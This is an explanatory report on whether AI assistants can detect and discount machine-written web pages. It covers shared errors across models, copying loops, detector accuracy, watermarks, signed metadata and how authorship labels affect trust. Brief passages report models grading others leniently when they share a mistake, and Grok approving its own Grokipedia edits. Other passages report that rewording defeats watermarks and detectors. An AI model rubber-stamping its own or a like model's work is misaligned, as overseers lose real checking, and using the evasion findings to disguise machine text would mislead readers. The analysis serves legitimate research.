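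Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.7 votes.

*SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to labelling products for online shops. Its 21 judges, made by combining models with different prompts, had an average correlation of 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel beat every individual judge, whereas in Kohli's tests the best single model did about as well as the panel or better. Judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 across families, so switching to a model from another family added more independence than rewording the prompt did.

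The most recent figures are lower still. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 openly available models judge whether claims were true. The errors in the models' written answers had an average correlation of about 0.25, at which ten sources provide about as much evidence as three independent ones. The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a verdict from the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families.

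None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. If the pattern Kim and colleagues found still holds, those models will make fewer errors, but their errors will be more alike.

### How much a second page adds

Gorbett and colleagues also give a formula that shows what correlation does to agreement between two sources. If the sources are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both are wrong with probability

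p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first part is the chance that two independent sources are both wrong, and the second is the increase due to correlation. At the illustrative error rate of 25% for each machine-written page, two independent pages are both wrong 6% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, this rises to 21%.

Suppose an assistant starts out thinking a market is as likely to be open as closed, and then finds two such pages that list it as open. The chance that they are right is:

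| Correlation between errors | Chance that the market is open |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 90% |
| 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.77 | 77% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 75% |

One page alone would have justified 75% confidence. The second page adds ten percentage points if the correlation is the one Gorbett and colleagues found for written answers, but only two if it is the one Spiro found. If the lower correlation is closer to the truth, an assistant that treated all machine-written pages as a single source would discard useful evidence.

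Choosing a second source written by a different model is a weak precaution if that model is no more accurate than the first. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests with the same type of probe, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims. Two models from different families both accepted 8.9%, only slightly less despite the lower correlation.

### Pages are more than a model's memory

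All these correlations come from models answering set questions, mostly from memory or from a sentence or two of text. A model writing a page for publication may instead work from a document it was given, and the page's errors then depend partly on that document. Suppose two publishers ask the same model to write about when the market at Cai Be opens. If neither gives it a document, both pages may contain the same outdated hours from the model's training data. If one publisher supplies the stallholder's notes and the other a tour operator's current timetable, the pages will share a mistake only if both documents contain it or the model garbles both in the same way. The effective number of sources could then be close to two, even though the same model wrote both pages.

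If both publishers' models search the web and find the same inaccurate LinkedIn profile, the two pages will repeat its error even if the models are very different.

People also copy errors from one another. In 1887 a Czech journal published an article by Jaroslav Hlava about dysentery but left out his name. Later authors mistook the title, "O úplavici", for the author's name, and the medical literature cited a "Dr O. Uplavici" for 50 years, as *Can we cite Wikipedia?* recounts. Counting the papers that cited him would have misled a reader into thinking he was real.

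Models may have learned some of their shared errors from people. Spiro compared how far forecasts by people and by models leaned towards "yes" in five subject areas. Before the release of ChatGPT, the human and machine patterns had a correlation of 0.87, so people were already making similar mistakes without chatbots. With only five subject areas, though, the correlation could be a coincidence.

An assistant would therefore do better to check which documents a page relies on than to assume the same error correlation for all machine-written pages. If a page names no documents, a correlation between 0.25 and 0.4 is a more reasonable guess than 0 or 0.77, although it isn't a measurement of web pages.

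### When a model checks another model's work

Shared errors are also a problem for people who want assistants to ignore authorship and check each claim, because the assistant doing the checking is a language model too. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers against their own. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger when both models came from the same company.

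An assistant that judges a page's claims by whether they sound right has the same weakness. Checking a census table or an official notice avoids most of it, because the correct figure is on the page whatever the model remembers. Asking a second model is much less useful. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The tests paired each false claim with a true one, so false claims were far more common than on most web pages, but the results show that agreement alone can be a poor way to screen them out.

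Shared judgements can also shut out good sources. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and 20 careful human recruiters would also have agreed about many of them. But if assistants' judgements of web pages are similarly correlated, when one assistant undervalues a site, others are more likely to undervalue it too.

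### Pages written from other machine-written pages

A feedback loop can form if an assistant cites a machine-written page, somebody has a model turn the answer into a new page, and another assistant cites that one. A simple calculation shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose that pages based on an original document get 5% of their claims wrong, and that copying a claim from an earlier page introduces an error into 5% of the claims that were still right. Each round of new pages replaces the last. If c is the share of claims that come from earlier pages and E is the current error rate, the next round's error rate is

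c(E + 0.05(1 − E)) + 0.05(1 − c).

If 90% of claims come from earlier pages, the error rate rises from 5% to 9% after one round and 21% after five. It eventually levels off, at a point that depends on how much copying there is and whether anybody corrects mistakes along the way:

| Claims taken from earlier pages | Eventual error rate, no corrections | Eventual error rate if each copy corrects a fifth of errors |
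|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 8% |
| 90% | 34% | 15% |
| All | 100% | 20% |

A steady supply of pages based on original documents keeps the error rate down, and so does even modest checking. Human copyists with the same habits would produce the same error rate, but models speed up the cycle of copying. An assistant that prefers machine-written pages would increase the share of copied material.

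By early 2026, Grok was both suggesting and approving most of the changes to Grokipedia's articles, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). A model that reviews its own suggestion is unlikely to catch an error it would make again, so the articles get much less checking than the number of approved edits suggests.

Spiro provides some evidence on whether models' errors spread to people, who might then write them into new pages. The study covered 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards those of three models, but only about as much as one would expect from people learning more about the outcomes. The study was too small to rule out a modest influence, and Metaculus attracts skilled forecasters, who were much more accurate than all three models. A traveller who has never heard of Cai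 Be has much less reason than those forecasters to doubt what an assistant says.

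## Whether machine authorship can be detected

An assistant must identify a page as machine-written before it can discount the page or warn a reader about it. Hardly any publishers disclose machine authorship, so the assistant usually has to judge from the text alone. The best detectors now rarely misclassify ordinary human-written English prose as machine-written. They are less reliable on very short pages, machine-written text that someone has reworked, and human-written text that a model has edited.

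### How a detector reaches a verdict

To build a detector, engineers collect texts known to be written by people, often from before ChatGPT, and have models write similar ones. A program learns from these labelled examples to score texts, usually from 0 to 1, with higher scores for machine-written texts and lower scores for human ones. It can then score texts that were not among the examples.

A detector trained on human-written and machine-written text learns whatever separates the two, which may not be what the engineers had in mind. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025) describes an early version of Pangram, the detector that Emi's company sells, which had learned to recognise human-written Wikipedia articles by the odd way one dataset formatted the pronunciation of names. It did well on test articles from that dataset but badly on articles that staff had collected by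 hand. Researchers writing in *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), from the US National Security Agency's journal *The Next Wave*, found that their own detectors got worse when the text came from an unfamiliar model, topic or genre, all of which an assistant encounters every day.

A score becomes a verdict only when somebody sets a threshold, above which the detector flags the text. Raising it reduces the false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, but increases the miss rate, the share of machine-written texts that it passes as human. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured both on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020 and equally large sets by four models. These are the results for two detectors, with the miss rates for text by Claude Opus 4:

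| Threshold | Pangram: false positives / misses | Originality.ai: false positives / misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10% / 1.2% | 0.27% / 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.00% / 2.2% | 0.11% / 37% |
| 0.9 | 0.00% / 2.9% | 0.11% / 42% |

Much of Originality.ai's apparently poor performance here comes from the choice of threshold. Jabarian and Imas picked the best threshold for each genre. For novels it was 0.0032, and at that threshold the detector missed only 0.2% of the novel passages by Claude Opus 4. So a score of 0.1 can mean very different things in different detectors.

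Detector companies tend to set the threshold high because many of their customers are schools, where a false positive can mean accusing an innocent student. Emi adds that Pangram's training penalises a mistake on a human text much more heavily than a mistake on a machine-written one. An assistant that would only slightly lower its confidence in a flagged source might reasonably use a lower threshold.

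### The tests behind the audit

Before auditing the pages that assistants cite, Allaham and Diakopoulos tested two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. They used 200 human-written texts from before 2022, split equally among research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles, and 200 texts of the same kinds written by three recent models. Neither detector made a mistake. That is impressive, but a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of classifying all 200 human texts correctly.

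The detectors did much worse on pages from the web. Allaham and Diakopoulos sampled 15 recent articles from each of seven sites that journalists had reported as publishing AI text. Pangram labeled 33 of the 105 articles human and GPTZero labeled 32 human, after the researchers reclassified each "mixed" verdict as either human or AI. If models wrote all 105, the miss rates were about 31% and 30%.

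But nobody knows who wrote those articles. Allaham and Diakopoulos assumed that all 105 were machine-written because of the journalists' reports, but a site that publishes a lot of AI text may still employ some human writers. Both detectors judged 63 articles to be AI and 23 to be human, and they disagreed on the other 19. If people wrote those 23 and models wrote the other 82, Pangram missed 12% of the machine-written articles and GPTZero missed 11%. Both detectors could also have missed the same 23 machine-written articles, since companies train their detectors on similar material.

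The choice of detector can change the result quite a lot. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. The detectors agreed on 88%. Of the 118 disagreements, 108 were articles that Pangram labelled AI and GPTZero labelled human.

### Longer, shorter and reworked texts

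In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested three detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words by well-known bloggers, novelists and scientists, all written before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as machine-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also found that Originality.ai flags too much human text. Such errors could affect the figures on Google's AI Overviews that came from the same company's detector. But 16 of the 19 wrong flags were on fiction, so the problem may be small for pages about health or finance.

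Epoch AI also had three models write on similar subjects from a simple request, and no detector missed more than two of those 297 passages. When the models imitated particular authors, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages. They missed about a quarter of the scientific writing.

Reworking a model's text also generally makes it harder to detect. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, GPTZero missed about half or more of the reworked passages in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all of them. A discount that depends on a detector will therefore fall most reliably on people who never thought to disguise a model's work, like the stallholder who had a model turn her Vietnamese notes into an English page.

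Detectors are also less reliable on very short texts. Pangram flagged 2.5% of human-written restaurant reviews under 50 words as machine-written, compared with 0.75% of human-written restaurant reviews overall. GPTZero missed 17% of the short reviews by Claude Opus 4, and Originality.ai gave no score for some short texts. These groups were small, with about 30 reviews by each model. A page giving a market's name, address and hours can easily be that short. Emi advises against using Pangram on brief lists, tables and template-based writing, and many pages about opening hours fit that description.

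### Asking a general model

In May 2026 people mocked the literary magazine *Granta* for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story the magazine had published. By December it was reasonable to ask a model that question. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models one text at a time, without web access, and asked who had written it. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts, the same as the latest version of Pangram, an AI-text detector. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts, while Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works at Pangram, though Gemini's result does little to promote the company's product.

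An assistant might therefore use its own model to judge its sources. The model can also quote the phrases that led to its verdict, which gives a site's owner specific evidence to dispute. But assistants often run on small, cheap models, which did much worse at detection. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite wrongly flagged 18% of the human-written texts in the full collection.

Cost is an obstacle to detection. Desai and colleagues put the standard price of checking 1,000 documents, averaging 751 words each, at $376 with Pangram and $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. At those prices, checking the 26 pages that a typical search returned in Chen and Koudas's data would cost nearly $10 with Pangram and about 70 cents with Sol. A company is unlikely to pay that for every question about a market, so it would have to check each page once and store the result, or check only the few pages it meant to cite.

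Some researchers think detectors shouldn't be used for important decisions at all. Patrick Traynor and colleagues examined commercial detectors for scientific papers and called them "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts", according to the University of Florida's *Watching the detectors*. Epoch AI's detectors also performed worst on scientific writing, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. A tool can be accurate on ordinary text and still be a poor basis for ending somebody's career.

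### When a person writes and a model edits

These error rates come mainly from comparing text that a person wrote alone with text that a model wrote alone, but much of the web is a mixture of the two. Ong's detector classed most of the pages cited in AI Overviews as mixtures.

People who test detectors and people who sell them disagree about how much AI editing makes a text machine-written. Desai and colleagues count the prose of any text that has passed through a model as AI, however light the edit. The lightest edits in one of their datasets typically changed only 2% of the words. The detector Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only once the editing passes a certain amount, so Desai and colleagues didn't score it on edited texts. The stricter definition may be right for a university that forbids all use of AI, but if an assistant is meant to discount pages a model wrote wholly or mostly,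 a flag on a text with 2% of its words changed is a false positive.

A "mixed" verdict doesn't solve this. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both had very low false-positive rates when only the verdict "AI" counted. Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" counted too, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted low-confidence verdicts. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested detectors on reviews that models had polished and concluded that such policies can't currently be enforced. An assistant that tried to discount generated pages but not polished ones would face the same difficulty.

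Newer systems may do better. Pangram says the fourth version of its detector can tell light polishing from full generation, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately who had supplied a text's ideas and who had written its prose. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or reworded the prose, the three strongest models in the full test correctly attributed the prose to a model 81% to 83% of the time and the ideas to a person 97% to 98% of the time. If this carried over to the web, an assistant could recognise the stallholder's page as a person's account in a model's words. But it might classify a content farm's rewording of somebody else's guidebook the same way, because that also contains a person's ideas.

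Detectors are even less suited to judging single sentences. In a small set of trials, *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) found that identical sentences changed category when the text around them changed. Pangram rated a published article as 93% human, although the article attributed many of its passages to ChatGPT. An assistant that takes one claim from a long page can't assume that a detector's rating of the whole page applies to the sentence containing that claim.

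### Second-language writers

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven widely used detectors wrongly flagged as machine-written more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict, and learners tend to use common words and simple sentences, which are easy to predict. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which retells the study, reports that the detectors flagged fewer of the learners' essays as machine-written after ChatGPT had enriched their vocabulary.

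That result applies to the detectors of 2023. Pangram doesn't use perplexity, and it flagged none of the English texts in Desai and colleagues' false-positive test. Those texts included 657 essays by English learners, so its error rate on such essays is probably below 0.5%. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported that a significant gap between native and non-native writers remained only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The stallholder's page may well be shorter than that. There are also anecdotes of people and detectors mistaking autistic writers' prose for a model's.

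*Style as a Confound* (2026) still describes higher false-positive rates for non-native writers as a common finding. It compares original and edited versions of the same authors' academic writing to separate the effects of style and subject. The pattern also depends on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the reverse of what Liang and colleagues found in English.

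There is much less evidence for languages other than English. Emi's own figures put the false-positive rate for human-written Wikipedia pages at 0.016% in English, 0.07% in Spanish and 0.08% in Arabic. All three rates are low, but the Arabic rate is five times the English one. Desai and colleagues left non-English texts out of their false-positive test because they suspected that some involved machine translation. Good results on English essays are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a page in Vietnamese.

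### What a flag means among 1,000 pages

The share of a detector's flags that are right depends on how many of the pages are machine-written. If 160 of 1,000 pages are machine-written, a detector with a miss rate of 31% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 110 of them and wrongly flags 8 of the 840 human-written pages, so about 93% of its flags are right. It misses the other 50, which make up nearly 6% of the pages it doesn't flag.

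If only 20 of the 1,000 pages are machine-written, the same detector flags 14 of them and 10 human-written pages, so only about 58% of its flags are correct.

A false-positive rate of 1% may be too pessimistic. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite a claim of roughly 1 in 10,000 from the companies, though GPTZero has also published a figure of 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). The lower rate makes a large difference to the flags and almost none to the pages that the detector passes:

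| Machine-written share | False-positive rate | Flags that are right | Unflagged pages that are machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1% | 93% | 5.6% |
| 16% | 0.01% | 99.9% | 5.6% |
| 2% | 1% | 58% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 0.01% | 99.3% | 0.6% |

The companies' claim is plausible for long English texts that no model has edited. A test of 9,687 such texts produced no false positives, which suggests a true rate below about 1 in 3,200, but the test was too small to confirm a rate of 1 in 10,000. Pangram now claims that its fourth version wrongly flags 1 in 24,000 human texts and catches 99.66% of AI text.

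The lower rows of the table matter most for trusted sites, where machine-written pages are rare. The audit flagged 15 of 1,180 Wikipedia pages. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 12 of 1,180 human-written pages, so most of the 15 could be mistakes. At Emi's rate for English Wikipedia, the expected number of wrong flags is 0.2, so nearly all 15 pages would be machine-written.

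Edited text could make these figures much worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a model had lightly edited 200 of the 840 human-written pages, and that the detector flagged 40% of those. That would add nearly 80 unwanted flags, and the share of flags that are right would fall from 93% to 56%. A company's false-positive rate doesn't cover human writing that a model has lightly edited.

The audit's 16% is the share of pages the detector flagged, so it needs correcting upward to estimate the share that is machine-written. With a 31% miss rate and a 1% false-positive rate, about 22% of pages would have to be machine-written for the detector to flag 16%. If the miss rate were 12%, the machine-written share would be about 17%.

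### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that a model adds as it writes, so that detection doesn't depend on guessing from style. In a simple version, a secret key marks half of all possible words as favoured at each point in the text, and the model chooses those words more often when several would fit. Anyone with the key can then count the favoured words. Somebody writing without the key will use about 100 of them in a 200-word passage, give or take seven. A watermarked passage might contain 130, a count that would occur by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 passages.

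SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, is a more elaborate watermark that chooses words through small knockout rounds between candidates, decided partly by a key. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as part of a family of watermarks that also covers images, audio and video. According to *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon* (Bergmann, 2026), Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text. OpenAI followed in October, in response to the EU's rules.

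Editing makes OpenAI's text watermark harder to detect. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that at a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words), but only 17% once a quarter of the words have changed. OpenAI describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

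An assistant can detect a watermark only if the model's developer added one and whoever holds the key lets the assistant check for it. OpenAI is giving researchers access first, so a rival's assistant may not be able to read its watermark for some time. The Next Wave points out that people who run a model on their own computers can turn watermarking off.

A missing watermark therefore proves very little, as Southern (2026) also says in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*. Suppose half of all machine-written pages came from models that mark their text, and nobody had edited them. With OpenAI's detection rates, the machine-written share among pages with no detected mark would fall from 16% to 10%. If somebody had changed a quarter of the words on each page, it would fall only to 15%. A detected mark is better evidence, but only that a model produced the wording,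 and the stallholder's translated notes would carry one too.

### Signed metadata

C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, lets software attach a signed record to a file. The record lists which tool made the file and what later tools did to it. It also includes a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the content. The software signs the record with a private key, and anyone can check the signature. A valid signature shows who made the record and that the file hasn't changed since. It doesn't show that the record is true, because a publisher can sign a false statement.

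A record of who or what wrote a page requires more cooperation than a watermark. The publisher or toolmaker has to create the record, every program that handles the page has to keep it, and the assistant has to read it. A paragraph copied into another page loses the record. Few text pages have one at all, so for now a missing record doesn't show whether a person or a machine wrote the page.

A missing signature could become informative if a publisher promised to sign everything. If Nvidia had signed every page on its site, an assistant could have used the missing signatures to determine that the spam on the hijacked subdomain wasn't Nvidia's. That is more useful than determining that a model wrote it.

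### Publishers' statements and reputations

A publisher's statement that it uses AI is strong evidence that it does, since few sites would claim this falsely. But this evidence depends on publishers' willingness to disclose, and both the study of American newspapers and the audit found that such statements are rare. The absence of a statement is therefore little evidence that people wrote the text, and a claim that people wrote every word is only as credible as the publisher making it.

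An assistant can judge a site's reputation without the site's cooperation, but somebody has to examine enough of its pages. An imperfect detector works well for this. Suppose a detector misses 31% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If an assistant tests ten pages and flags the site when the detector flags at least five, it will catch about 94% of fully machine-written sites. It would wrongly flag fewer than one human-written site in a million if the detector's mistakes were independent. They aren't quite independent, because one author's style or one template can trigger the same mistake on every page, but the improvement over testing a single page is still large.

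A site's record can also outweigh the detector's result for a single page. On a site where 90% of pages are machine-written, a page the detector doesn't flag still has a 74% chance of being machine-written. A site with no record, such as the stallholder's, may just be new, so the lack of a record doesn't show whether a person or a machine wrote the page, though it gives the assistant less reason to trust it.

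### How accurate is accurate enough

A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 31% is accurate enough for a small discount, because the assistant can shrink the discount to match its uncertainty. Under the earlier invented rates, in which human-written pages are right 90% of the time and machine-written ones 75%, a flag that is 93% likely to be right lowers confidence in a page to 76%, while one that is only 58% likely to be right lowers it to 81%. A machine-written page that the detector misses gets too much trust, as it would have without a detector. The discount becomes unfair if false positives fall mainly on one group, so the detector should also meet the 1% rate on short texts by second-language writers.

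Exclusion can't shrink in this way, because a page is either in or out. If a designer accepts that one in 20 excluded pages will be excluded wrongly, the detector needs a false-positive rate of about 0.7% when 16% of pages are machine-written, and about 0.07% when 2% are. The best detectors appear to meet the stricter figure on long, unedited English text. None has been shown to meet it on edited text, so excluding whole sites after testing many pages is much safer than excluding single pages. Misses matter less here, since a filter that misses a third of machine-written pages still removes the rest.

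A public label needs the lowest error rates, because everyone who asks will see a claim about somebody's work. If 2% of pages are machine-written, keeping wrong labels to one in 100 requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 7,000. The companies claim rates that low, but the independent tests can't confirm them. The miss rate matters too, because readers will assume that a human wrote any unlabelled page. If 16% of all pages are machine-written, the detector can miss only about 5% of them to keep the machine-written share of unlabelled pages to 1%. A detector's result can justify labelling a long English page "may be AI-generated", but an unqualified "AI-generated" label should require the publisher's own statement or a signed record.

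## What labels do to readers' trust

Readers may not react to a correct "AI-generated" label as its designers hope. The label could change how much they believe a text, how well they distinguish true texts from false ones, or whether they open the source and look for another. A study that measures one of these effects provides little evidence about the others.

Suppose travellers rate market listings for accuracy out of ten, giving true listings an average of 7 and false ones 5. If a label lowers both averages by one point, travellers trust the listings less but are no better at telling which are true, because the gap is still two points. If it lowers the false listings by three points and the true ones by one, the gap grows to four. The ratings don't show whether travellers checked the listings, for example by phoning the market.

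### Headlines

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which nearly 2,000 Americans saw 16 news headlines, half true and half false. For each headline, some participants saw the original and others saw a version that ChatGPT had written from the same article. Depending on the group, the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" appeared on none, half or all of the machine-written headlines, or on half of the machine-written and half of the original ones. Participants rated either how accurate the headlines were or how likely they would be to share them, from 1 to 6.

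The "AI-generated" label lowered the ratings of machine-written headlines by 0.17 points. Accuracy ratings fell by 0.21 points, while willingness to share fell by 0.12, which could be due to chance. People rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones. Human-written headlines wrongly labeled as AI-generated lost about as much as correctly labeled machine-written ones, so a detector's mistake would hurt a human writer about as much as a correct label hurts a content farm. Overall, the label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for the label "False", so participants evidently didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

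The label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, so it didn't help readers tell them apart. This is the disclosure penalty, where people trust a text or its author less when AI use is disclosed, whether or not the text is accurate.

It is reasonable to doubt machine-written headlines if they are wrong more often, so the penalty is unfair only if it is larger than the real difference in accuracy. That difference was probably small in this experiment, because ChatGPT had the full article to work from. Without labels, people rated its headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, and the label roughly cancelled that advantage.

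Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, to find the reason for the penalty. Some participants first read one of three definitions of "AI-generated". In the first, a journalist wrote the article and AI polished it. In the second, a journalist chose the topic and supplied sources, and AI wrote a first draft. In the third, AI chose the topic and wrote everything. The label measurably lowered ratings only among people who had read the third definition or none. People who see the label without an explanation apparently assume that no human was involved.

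That assumption would be wrong about the stallholder's page, because she supplied the facts. "Written from a stallholder's notes with AI" would probably reduce trust in her page less than "AI-generated", but an assistant rarely knows enough about a page to use the longer wording. Naming the evidence may also help. Altay and Gilardi cite earlier work by Toff and Simon, who found that people trusted news articles less when they were labeled as AI-generated. They also found that the effect was much smaller when readers saw a list of the sources the AI had used.

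### Misleading images

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023 (*Labeling AI-generated media online*, 2025). Each person saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, such as one that seemed to show Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post's claim.

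In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23, though the difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, a label describing the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34.

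Every post in these experiments was misleading, so any loss of belief was an improvement, and the results don't show whether the labels would help people tell accurate posts from misleading ones. An image also serves as evidence that something happened, and it loses that role once viewers learn a model made it, whereas a sentence giving a market's opening hours can be correct whoever wrote it.

### Health answers

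Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) separated what people think of a text from what they think of its label. They had 142 people rate their trust in answers to health questions. Half read answers by health professionals and half read answers by a language model, but each person saw some answers labelled "human professional" and some labelled "AI", regardless of who had written them.

People trusted the "human professional" label more, giving answers that carried it an average of 4.04 out of 5, compared with 3.82 for answers labeled as AI. The real author made less difference, and people slightly preferred the model's answers, which averaged 3.97, to the professionals', which averaged 3.89.

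The gap of 0.22 probably overstates how much an AI label reduces trust. Nobody rated unlabelled answers, and the human label also claimed professional expertise, so part of the gap may reflect extra trust in professionals rather than reduced trust in AI. Also, about nine in ten participants were under 35. Zhang, Huang and colleagues cite another experiment on health content, Li and Yang (2024), in which AI labels had no significant effect overall. It is therefore unclear whether an AI label on a source would make a patient asking about combining medicines noticeably more careful.

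### Research summaries

Expert readers may not penalise machine-written text, at least when they judge it on its own. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with a background in machine learning or computing to judge summaries of research papers. Each summary had three versions, which were the authors' own, one edited by a small model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. Some participants knew which version they were reading, and the rest had to guess. Those who guessed were right 35 times out of 98, about the rate expected by chance.

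The figures below are average trust scores on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Version | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Edited by a model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by a model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

In the study by Akpinar and colleagues, disclosure hardly changed trust in fully machine-written summaries but raised trust in the other two versions, so the machine-written summaries went from slightly ahead to clearly behind. This gives little support to the researchers' suggestion that disclosure itself builds trust even in fully machine-written summaries. With so few participants, these shifts may partly be chance. If they are real, a label can put a page at a disadvantage without lowering anyone's opinion of it, because an assistant's readers usually compare several links.

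Readers who knew who had written each summary also liked human work that a model had edited. They picked it over the other two versions 55% of the time, whereas readers who had to guess had no clear favourite. Everyone in the study had used language models, and a general audience might be less welcoming. *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (Harasta, Novotná and Savelka, 2024) found that 75 lawyers and law students clearly preferred legal documents they believed a person had written.

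### Choosing between texts

Labels have larger effects when people must choose. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, collected 16,200 judgements from online workers, who compared a human-written text with a machine-written one and picked the better. Some pairs had no labels, some had correct labels and some had the labels swapped. The table gives the share of choices that went to the text a person had really written:

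| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording an encyclopedia entry | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summarising a news article | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Arguing for a position | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Whichever text had the label "Human Generated" gained about 15 to 21 percentage points. A forced choice can make a weak preference look strong, because someone who only slightly prefers the human label still has to pick one text. But people face a similar choice when they decide which of an assistant's links to open.

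Two more results suggest that labels matter more when human and machine texts appear together, as they usually do in an assistant's links. Altay and Gilardi cite Longoni and colleagues, who found that an AI label, compared with a human one, lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines by 1.9 percentage points when people saw only one kind of label and by 3.63 when they saw both. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written Airbnb profiles. Saying that AI had written a profile reduced trust only when people believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles.

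It is harder to say whether a label makes a text less persuasive. In the third row of Zhu and colleagues' table, people chose which text supported its argument better, but nobody measured whether they changed their minds. A reader might rate an essay lower because of its label and still be convinced by it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Spearing and colleagues that suggests this can happen. Warnings that AI makes mistakes lowered people's trust in the system, but people still relied on particular misleading articles when they read them. A traveller could likewise distrust AI-written pages in general and still set out for Cai Be because one of them gave an exact opening time.

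### Trust in the person who discloses

A label also affects what readers think of the author. Across 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted a person or organisation less after it disclosed using AI, as LeeYouk reports in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026). This happened whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Akpinar and colleagues, describing the same work, say that trust fell because people saw using AI as less legitimate, and that it fell less among those with a positive view of AI.

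Akpinar and colleagues also cite a study by Rae in which an AI label did not change how much readers trusted the quality of a text, but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. A label on the stallholder's page could therefore damage her reputation with customers who still believe what she says about the market's hours.

### Labels compared with a display of evidence

Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested an authorship label and a display of supporting evidence in the same experiment that found readers couldn't pick out fluent fabrications from the text alone. The 81 non-expert participants each read three short summaries about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. The fabricated ones contained inventions such as a Chinese "Hua Dynasty" and a molecule called "Theanine-B". Each person saw one summary with no label, one with a "Made with AI" banner, and one beside a panel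 called Provenance Density, which listed sources and showed the number of verified claims, such as five out of five.

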